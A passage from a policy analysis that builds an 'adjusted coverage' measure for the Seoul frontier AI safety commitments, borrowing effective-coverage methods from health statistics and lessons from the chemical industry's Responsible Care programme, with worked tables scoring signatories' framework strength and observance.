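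The method used for climate pledges suits pause commitments, which most companies haven't yet had to honour. An analyst could rate each commitment by whether a court could enforce it, whether the company has named who would order a halt and how, and whether its current conduct is consistent with stopping. These ratings would be reported alongside the observance record. The method works badly for adding promises together. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so one country's cuts partly make up for another's failure. But if a single developer releases a catastrophic model, the others' restraint may not compensate at all.

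### Effective coverage in health

Health statisticians have worked on this problem for almost fifty years. They usually define coverage, as WHO's *Health service delivery* (2010) does, as the proportion of people needing a service who receive it. The denominator leaves out people who don't need the service, just as a count of companies under rules for severe risks should leave out firms whose systems couldn't pose them.

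Tanahashi (1978), in *Health service coverage and its evaluation*, treated coverage as a process that runs from allocating resources to achieving the intended result. He measured it at each stage as a ratio to the same target population. The stages are whether a service is available, whether people can reach it, whether they find it acceptable, whether they use it, and whether it works for them. Suppose a clinic has enough vaccine for 90% of local children, 80% live close enough to visit, and 40% come. The large drop is among children who live close enough to visit, so buying more vaccine would do little.

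Effective coverage combines use of a service with its quality. For a treatment whose success is easy to check, the calculation is

$$\text{effective coverage} = \frac{\text{people treated}}{\text{people in need}} \times \frac{\text{people treated successfully}}{\text{people treated}}.$$

In an invented district, 1,000 adults have high blood pressure. Clinics treat 500 of them and control the blood pressure of 200. Plain coverage is 50% and quality is 40%, so effective coverage is their product, 20%. The product is exact because the number treated cancels, leaving 200 out of 1,000.

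To average effective coverage across districts, health statisticians need to multiply each district's treatment rate by its success rate first. Suppose two districts have equal numbers of patients. The first treats 90% and succeeds with 80% of those, for an effective coverage of 72%. The second treats 30% and succeeds with 20% of those, for 6%. The average is 39%, but multiplying the average treatment rate of 60% by the average success rate of 50% gives only 30%. An analyst of AI companies should likewise multiply within each company before adding companies up, because the companies that promise most may also keep a larger share of their promises.

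Quality of care is usually harder to measure than it is for blood pressure treatment. In *Monitoring Intervention Coverage in the Context of Universal Health Coverage*, Boerma, AbouZahr and colleagues recommended that coverage indicators ideally include quality. They noted that one indicator can capture both coverage and quality for hypertension, but that many other services need additional ones. They wanted countries to run regular household surveys that collect biological and clinical data, so that the figures don't depend only on what clinics record. *Effective coverage measurement in maternal, newborn, child, and adolescent health and nutrition*, by researchers at WHO, UNICEF and the University of the Western Cape, has since reviewed progress in such measurement.

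Tanahashi's stages are easy to apply to the Seoul signatories, because dividing each successive count (20, then 12, then 6) by 20 shows where companies drop out. The multiplication carries over less well. In the blood pressure example, both factors are shares of people, so their product is also a share. Strength and observance are judgements on a scale, so a company that scores 0.5 on each hasn't adopted a quarter of anything countable. Multiplying the scores is a reasonable convention, but the result is best read as an index.

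### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The closest precedent is Responsible Care, a set of rules the American chemical industry wrote for itself. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, public opinion turned against chemical companies in general. In 1989, the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes included over 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, emergencies and employee safety.

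The codes specified which procedures companies had to have but not how much pollution they had to cut. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel a member but had never done so for failing to meet the requirements, and a member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

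King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether self-regulation works when members face no penalties. Under one theory, peer pressure, shared values and the exchange of good practice would make members improve faster. Under the other, poor performers would join for the reputation and then do little, since nobody would catch them.

King and Lenox used the US Environmental Protection Agency's Toxic Release Inventory, which records factories' emissions of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of those firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, then predicted every facility's emissions from its size, its branch of the industry and the year. A facility that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty for its type. This kept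 a big plant from looking worse than a small one just because it produced more.

To compare rates of improvement, they estimated

$$I_{it} = \beta' x_{it} + \delta M_{it} + \varepsilon_{it},$$

where $I_{it}$ is firm $i$'s improvement over the year after $t$, $M_{it}$ is 1 if the firm belonged to Responsible Care and 0 otherwise, and $x_{it}$ holds other characteristics, including its size and starting emissions. If membership helped, $\delta$ should have been positive. For improvement relative to similar firms, it was negative and statistically significant, so members improved more slowly.

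That could still reflect an unmeasured lasting difference between the firms. King and Lenox therefore ran a second version that gave each firm its own constant, which removes any such difference. The effect of membership was no longer significant, but it was estimated only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox concluded that there was no evidence of a positive effect and advised caution about claiming a negative one.

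Larger and better-known companies joined more often, as did those that already had more emissions than similar firms. A list of members would therefore have been a poor guide to which companies were clean.

Members of Responsible Care improved no faster after 1990 than before, but a simple before-and-after comparison of the whole industry would have made the programme look like a success. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and its improvement sped up after 1990 because of firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care might have turned public attention toward non-members. If so, scoring only the members would miss this effect.

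Their measure covered emissions but not, for example, worker accidents, where members might have done better. Members may also have reported more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier at first. The statistical models explained only a small part of the variation in improvement, partly because a factory's emissions tend to drop suddenly when it installs new equipment.

More favourable accounts of Responsible Care measure other things or describe a later version of it. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop called it probably the world's leading voluntary environmental programme for a single industry and noted that chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions by 2000. The number of countries measures nominal coverage, so it doesn't contradict the finding about emissions. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that when Lenox presented follow-up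 research that year, an industry representative replied that the association had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. Basta, writing in the trade press, praised the programme's later mandatory compliance and auditing. If members did better under those rules, it would support King and Lenox's argument, because they had proposed sanctions administered by "informed outsiders".

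They contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that researchers had credited with reducing the risk of accidents. The institute worked with fewer companies and was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could punish offenders. It twice passed its own assessment to the Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on impartial evaluation and on either pressure from nongovernmental organisations or the threat of government regulation.

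Responsible Care, like the Seoul commitments, lets companies set their own limits and report on themselves. This is a good reason to give companies low observance scores when their own reports are the only evidence, until outside evidence supports higher ones.

King and Lenox, though, could compare 160 members with well over a thousand other firms, while an analyst of AI has almost no other companies to compare with the signatories. Most leading American developers signed at Seoul. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, but they also work under Chinese regulation, so any difference in their conduct could come from the law, the pledge or the companies themselves.

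## Calculating an adjusted coverage figure

Once each signatory has a strength score and an observance score, its credit in the coverage formula is the product of the two. Adjusted coverage is then

$$C_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i s_i o_i}{\sum_{i \in N} w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of company $i$, $s_i$ its strength and $o_i$ its observance. A company without a framework has $s_i = 0$, so it adds nothing to the total however it behaves, and the analyst doesn't have to invent an observance score for it.

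Multiplying is more than a convention if both scores use the same list of promises. Suppose an analyst lists everything an ideal framework would promise and gives each promise $j$ some importance points, $a_j$. Let $P_i$ be the promises that company $i$ made, and $k_{ij}$ its credit for keeping each one. Strength is the share of all the points that the company promised, and observance is the share of the promised points that it kept, so

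$$s_i o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in P_i} a_j}{\sum_{j} a_j} \times \frac{\sum_{j \in P_i} a_j k_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in P_i} a_j} = \frac{\sum_{j \in P_i} a_j k_{ij}}{\sum_{j} a_j}.$$

Multiplying strength by observance cancels the promised points and leaves the share of the ideal list that the company both promised and did. For example, if the list is worth 50 points, and a company promises 17 of them and breaks one promise worth 4, its strength is 34% (17/50), its observance is 76% (13/17), and the product is 26% (13/50).

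The cancellation fails when the two scores are based on different lists of items, as all the published scores are. SaferAI scores frameworks on 65 criteria and the White House study scores conduct on 30 indicators, so multiplying their scores gives only an index.

### Multiplying, averaging or taking the lower score

The other obvious ways to combine two scores are to average them or to use the lower one. Four hypothetical companies illustrate how the results differ.

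| Company | Strength | Observance | Product | Lower score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a lot and mostly delivers | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Promises nothing and keeps to it | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Promises a lot and breaks most of it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Middling on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Averaging strength and observance is the worst of the three methods. It gives half credit both to a company that kept an empty promise and to a company that broke nearly all of a demanding one. Using observance alone would be even worse, because the company that promised nothing would get the top score in the table, and any signatory could raise its score by deleting the commitments it found hard to keep.

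Using the lower of the two scores is a more serious alternative. It gives no credit for empty promises, and readers can see which of the two problems is lowering a company's figure. It also avoids marking a company down twice when one fault, such as vague wording, has lowered both scores. But it ignores the higher score. A company with a strength of 0.2 would get the same credit whether it kept a quarter of its promises or all of them, which seems wrong for a measure meant to reflect conduct. It is better to prevent the double marking earlier, by leaving vague promises out of the observance score.

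### The 20 Seoul signatories

The table applies the formula to the Seoul signatories with equal weights. Strength is the company's SaferAI score, measured against SaferAI's ideal. Observance is the company's score in the White House study, which covers eight of the 12 companies with frameworks. The other four (G42, xAI, Magic and Naver) never signed the White House commitments, so the table counts their observance first as zero and then as one.

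| Company | All nine elements | Strength | Observance | Product, gaps as 0 | Product, gaps as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.272 | 0.272 |
| OpenAI | yes | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| G42 | yes | 0.24 | none | 0 | 0.240 |
| Meta | yes | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Google DeepMind | yes | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Microsoft | yes | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
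| Amazon | no | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| xAI | no | 0.16 | none | 0 | 0.160 |
| Nvidia | no | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Magic | no | 0.11 | none | 0 | 0.110 |
| Naver | no | 0.10 | none | 0 | 0.100 |
| Cohere | no | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Eight others | no | 0 | not scored | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6** | **2.29** | | **1.207** | **1.817** |
| **Divided by 20** | **30%** | **11.5%** | | **6.0%** | **9.1%** |

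The strength scores add up to 2.29, so the 20 signatures are equivalent to a little over two full-strength frameworks when measured against SaferAI's ideal. Dividing each score by the peer ceiling of 54% raises the total to 4.24, equivalent to 21.2% of the signatories.

Every input has its own date, and together the dates span about a year.

| What counts | Coverage | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
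| Signed | 100% | List last updated 7 February 2025 |
| Published a framework | 60% | December 2025 |
| Framework has all nine elements | 30% | December 2025 |
| Strength, against the peer ceiling | 21.2% | Framework texts of 2025 |
| Strength, against the ideal | 11.5% | Framework texts of 2025 |
| Strength times observance | 6.0% to 9.1% | Conduct up to 31 December 2024 |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also reports that eight of the 20 signatories had failed to publish a framework, including all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. It cites earlier work for the number, so it is weaker support than a fresh search. Its eight must include IBM and Samsung, whose documents METR lists separately.

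The rows are not successive reductions of one figure, because the 30% counts only complete frameworks, while the 11.5% includes partial credit for incomplete ones. An analyst can apply both rules by giving strength credit only to the six companies with complete frameworks. Their scores total 1.50, which lowers coverage to 7.5%.

Some disputes that affected the head count have much less effect on the strength figure. Leaving out Cohere, for example, lowers the share with a framework from 60% to 55%, but the strength figure only from 11.5% to 11.1%.

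The order of averaging and multiplying also makes a small difference. The eight companies with both scores average 21% on strength and 67.5% on observance, and using the product of those averages puts coverage at 5.7%. Multiplying within each company first gives 6.0%, because the companies that promised most also have some of the best observance scores.

The next table shows what the other combination rules would have produced from the same inputs.

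| Rule | Gaps as 0 | Gaps as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength times observance | 6.0% | 9.1% |
| Lower of the two scores | 8.4% | 11.5% |
| Average of the two scores | 19.2% | 29.2% |
| Observance alone | 27.0% | 47.0% |

The White House scores have no effect under the lower-score rule, because all eight companies score higher on observance than on strength. With the gaps counted as one, the rule returns the strength figure. Averaging triples the result, mostly because it credits companies for doing things their safety frameworks don't mention.

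### What is wrong with the observance step

The White House scores are the only published scores that follow a set of promises item by item for this many of the companies, but they are a poor fit because they concern a different pledge. Wang and colleagues gave points for watermarking, prizes for reporting flaws, and support for students and workers, which have little to do with whether a company respects its capability thresholds. The pledges overlap somewhat because the Seoul signatories reaffirmed a very similar list of practices. But SaferAI's strength scores are based on the frameworks, and the White House text has no thresholds and no promise to halt.

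The evidence is also too old, ending on 31 December 2024. The Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored dates from May 2025 and OpenAI's framework from April 2025. The calculation therefore discounts both texts for conduct that came before them.

A third fault is that the range is too narrow. The spread from 6.0% to 9.1% reflects only the four companies with no score. It treats the other eight scores as known, although most of the study's zeros mean that the researchers found no evidence either way. Counting those zeros in the companies' favour raises average observance across the study's 16 companies from 53% to 92%. If the eight scored companies here each had an observance of 92%, and the other four had kept all their commitments, coverage would be 10.8%. A fairer range is therefore about 6% to 11%. The top of that range is barely below the strength figure, so the observance step has added little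 information and a good deal of uncertainty.

An analyst who needs a middle value could fill the gaps with an estimate. Wang and colleagues found averages of 69.0% for the seven companies that signed in July 2023 and 44.6% for the eight that joined that September. They suspect the first group's business practices already matched the commitments better. G42, xAI, Magic and Naver signed neither time, so they probably resemble the later group more. Giving each of them 44.6% puts coverage at 7.4%. The analyst should label this figure a guess, because it applies the average of eight companies to four others.

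Newer conduct scores cover fewer companies. The Future of Life Institute graded five of the 12 on Risk Assessment in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C-plus, Meta a D-plus and xAI a D-minus. If observance is each company's grade points divided by 4.0, adjusted coverage is 3.0% with the seven ungraded companies set to zero and 8.2% with them set to one.

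| Observance input | Evidence ends | Companies scored, of 12 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House study | December 2024 | 8 | 6.0% to 9.1% |
| AI Safety Index, Risk Assessment | June 2026 | 5 | 3.0% to 8.2% |

The second row is more current, but it doesn't measure promises kept any better, because its grades are for the quality of testing, whether or not a company promised it. The lower figures come from a harsher scale and more gaps, so they don't show that companies became less faithful to their commitments between 2024 and 2026. I would keep the White House version as the worked example only because each of its scores refers to a promise.

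Better observance data would require companies to document what they did about each Seoul commitment. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar for future pledges, such as having signatories publish a report six months after signing on what they did for each commitment, and having the pledge itself specify what evidence would be enough.

### Bringing the strength scores up to date

The strength scores are also becoming outdated. According to the Future of Life Institute, three of the five leading developers that both it and SaferAI cover had a new text in force by June 2026.

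| Company | Framework in force in June 2026 | Later than the text SaferAI scored? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 | yes |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | yes |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | yes |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | no |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | no |

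Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta account for 0.75 of the 2.29 in the strength total, so about a third of the 11.5% is based on documents that have since changed. The share could be larger, since the Institute doesn't cover the other seven companies.

A company may also have more than one document to score, as Anthropic now does. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework defines a large-scale harm as, for example, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while its Responsible Scaling Policy reserves "catastrophic" for something much more extreme. SaferAI scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was the more comprehensive of the two at the time. An analyst who scored the Frontier Compliance Framework instead could get a different result even if Anthropic's conduct had not changed.

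Updating the total is simple. If company $i$'s scores change from $s_i$ and $o_i$ to $s_i'$ and $o_i'$, coverage changes by

$$\Delta C = \frac{w_i\,(s_i' o_i' - s_i o_i)}{\sum_{j \in N} w_j}.$$

With 20 companies weighted equally and no observance discount, changing one company's strength score by one percentage point changes coverage by 0.05 points. If the three new texts each scored five points higher or lower than the old ones, coverage would change by 0.75 points.

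The coverage total also changes little when companies abandon promises to pause, because SaferAI gives halting very little weight. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided such promises. Even if all four deleted them completely, their strength scores would fall by only 5.2 points combined, and coverage would fall from 11.5% to 11.2%.

Errors in the raters' judgement behave differently depending on whether the companies share them. Suppose that each of the 12 strength scores could be off by three points in either direction, independently of the others. The errors partly cancel, and the typical error in coverage is

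$$\frac{3\sqrt{12}}{20} \approx 0.5 \text{ points}.$$

If the raters were three points too strict with every framework, their errors would not cancel, and the total error would be $3 \times 12 / 20 = 1.8$ points. Shared strictness could be much greater than three points. Marking every criterion one step more generously would add about 10 points or more to each framework, which would raise coverage to at least 17%. The tables include decimal places so that readers can check the arithmetic, but a published figure should use whole numbers.

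### What weights do

Equal weighting gives Magic as much weight as Google DeepMind, regardless of size. Suppose instead that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft held 80% of all usage in equal parts, and the other 15 signatories shared the remaining 20% equally. These shares are invented. Weighted by usage, each of the five would count for 16%, and each of the others for about 1.3%.

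| What counts | Equal weights | Invented usage weights |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 100% | 100% |
| Published a framework | 60% | 89.3% |
| Framework has all nine elements | 30% | 81.3% |
| Strength, against the ideal | 11.5% | 21.5% |
| Strength times observance | 6.0% to 9.1% | 15.9% to 16.7% |

The strength figure nearly doubled even though no company's commitments changed. The counts in the second and third rows changed even more, because the five large companies all have complete frameworks. The range in the last row shrank to less than a point because the four companies without observance scores now have very little weight. The narrower range doesn't mean the evidence is better, since the White House scores for the big five are as old and as off-topic as before.

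The reason the total moves can be put in one line. If the weights add up to 1 and there are $n$ companies, then

$$\sum_i w_i c_i = \bar{c} + n \,\mathrm{Cov}(w, c),$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the plain average credit and $\mathrm{Cov}(w, c)$ is the covariance between weight and credit, which is positive when the bigger companies also earn more credit. Weights raise coverage in that case, lower it in the opposite case, and make no difference if size and credit are unrelated. A weighted average also can't exceed its largest item. So no set of weights can push the strength figure above Anthropic's 34%, even if Anthropic had every user in the world.

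The strength figure depends less on how the five companies split their 80% of usage than on the 80% itself. If one of them had 40% of usage and the other four had 10% each, the figure would range from 19.4% if Microsoft were the largest to 24.2% if Anthropic were. An analyst with rough usage figures can therefore still get a usable answer, provided they separate large companies from small ones correctly.

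All of these percentages are shares of the signatories, so a claim about the industry needs a denominator that includes non-signatories. With equal weights, adding DeepSeek and Alibaba raises the number of companies from 20 to 22 and lowers the strength figure from 11.5% to 10.4%. With usage weights, if non-signatories held a share $q$ of all usage, every figure would be multiplied by $1 - q$. If $q$ were 10%, the 21.5% figure would fall to 19.4%.

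Weighting by usage could count the same user twice when one company's product runs on another company's model. The Seoul commitments concern the developer's models, so it makes sense to assign that use to the company that built the model.

Which weights to use (equal, usage or compute) depends on the claim being made, and the analyst should choose them before calculating anything. Someone who tries all three and publishes the most convenient result can move the figure by ten points without saying anything false. Publishing results for at least two weightings removes most of the temptation to do this.

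### A reporting template

A coverage figure is easy to misquote, so it should appear with the entries that explain it. The table is a template, filled in for the Seoul signatories with equal weights.

| Entry | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| Regime | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 |
| Companies in the denominator | The 20 signatories; non-signatories left out |
| Weights | Equal; invented usage weights as a test |
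| Nominal coverage | 20 of 20, or 100% (UK government, list updated 7 February 2025) |
| After requiring a framework | 12 of 20, or 60% (METR, December 2025) |
| After strength | 11% of the ideal, 21% of the peer ceiling (Stelling and colleagues, texts of 2025) |
| After observance | 6% to 11% (Wang and colleagues, conduct to 31 December 2024, a different pledge) |
| Companies with no observance score | 4 of the 12 with frameworks |
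| Halting development | 8 of 20 had a condition for it in December 2025; 4 of those 8 had weakened or voided their pause pledges by June 2026 |
| Confirmed breaches | At least 7 signatories: 6 with no framework, and xAI for a late model card |
| Known changes since | New framework texts at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta |

Each discount has its own row, so a reader who rejects one can stop at the row above. For example, a reader who thinks the White House scores are useless here can use the 11% figure. One who distrusts SaferAI's ideal can use the peer ceiling instead, or go back to the count of frameworks.

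An analyst should name the regime a coverage figure refers to, because different measures can give the same percentage. Six of the 20 Seoul signatories (30%) signed the White House accord of September 2026, and 30% also have complete frameworks, but only four companies are in both groups. An analyst also shouldn't add the accord's coverage to Seoul's, since Hiscott and Hendrycks judge that the accord's commitments don't appear to go much further than those the leading developers had already made.

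In running text, the template might be shortened to: "All 20 Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework, and 12 had done so by December 2025. Scored against SaferAI's ideal, with each company counted equally, their written commitments amount to 11% coverage. Adjusted for what is known of their conduct, the figure is between 6% and 11%, but the evidence on conduct ends in 2024 and concerns an earlier pledge." A journalist will probably cut two of these three sentences, and the first is the least likely to mislead if it appears alone.

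The calculations should also be public. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence released the spreadsheet behind its scorecard of 42 government-listed practices, and readers can enter their own scores and see how the company totals change. Wang and colleagues published all 480 of their scores, each with a justification and references. A spreadsheet for adjusted coverage would need only one row per company, with columns for weight, strength, observance, dates and sources. A reader could then check a figure such as 11.5% in a few minutes.

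### The case against a single number

Many people who study these companies would rather not see a single number, and they have some strong arguments. An average doesn't show how credit is spread among companies. Coverage of 11.5% could mean that all 20 signatories have weak frameworks, or that two have nearly perfect ones and the other 18 have next to nothing. A regulator would treat those two industries differently. The actual Seoul figures are a mixture, with two companies near a third of the ideal, ten between 8% and 24%, and eight at zero.

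The average also lets one company's promises offset another's lack of them, which is hard to defend for severe risks. The total can stay almost the same even when its most important part collapses, as with the pause pledges.

Readers may wrongly infer from "11% coverage" that 11% of AI models are safe, or that the risk is 11% lower than it would otherwise be. They may also compare this year's figure with last year's even though the two rely on different raters.

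But the count of signatories is already in circulation, and it is the worst single number available. When a minister says that 20 companies have signed, listeners assume that coverage is close to 100%. Refusing to publish an adjusted figure leaves the count unchallenged. A table of 12 companies and 65 criteria is more informative, but few legislators will read it, and the rest will rely on the count.

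Calculating the figure also requires an analyst to state choices that otherwise stay hidden. Someone who writes that voluntary commitments are "broadly adopted but uneven in quality" has weighted the companies and scored their frameworks too, but without saying how. A critic of the 11.5% figure can change the step that seems wrong and see how much the result moves.

I find the reply persuasive only if the figure is published with its components. The objection about the pause pledges seems to me the strongest, and it is why halting has its own row in the template. The worry about how credit is spread is also easy to address by reporting how many signatories scored zero. For comparisons over time, an analyst can decline to publish a trend unless the raters, criteria and weights stayed the same.

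When there is room for only one figure, as in a headline or on a slide, the best choice for the Seoul signatories is the strength figure, preceded by "at most". Observance can't be higher than 1, so adjusting for it can't raise the total, and "at most 11% of SaferAI's ideal" will stay true for those framework texts whatever evidence about conduct turns up later.
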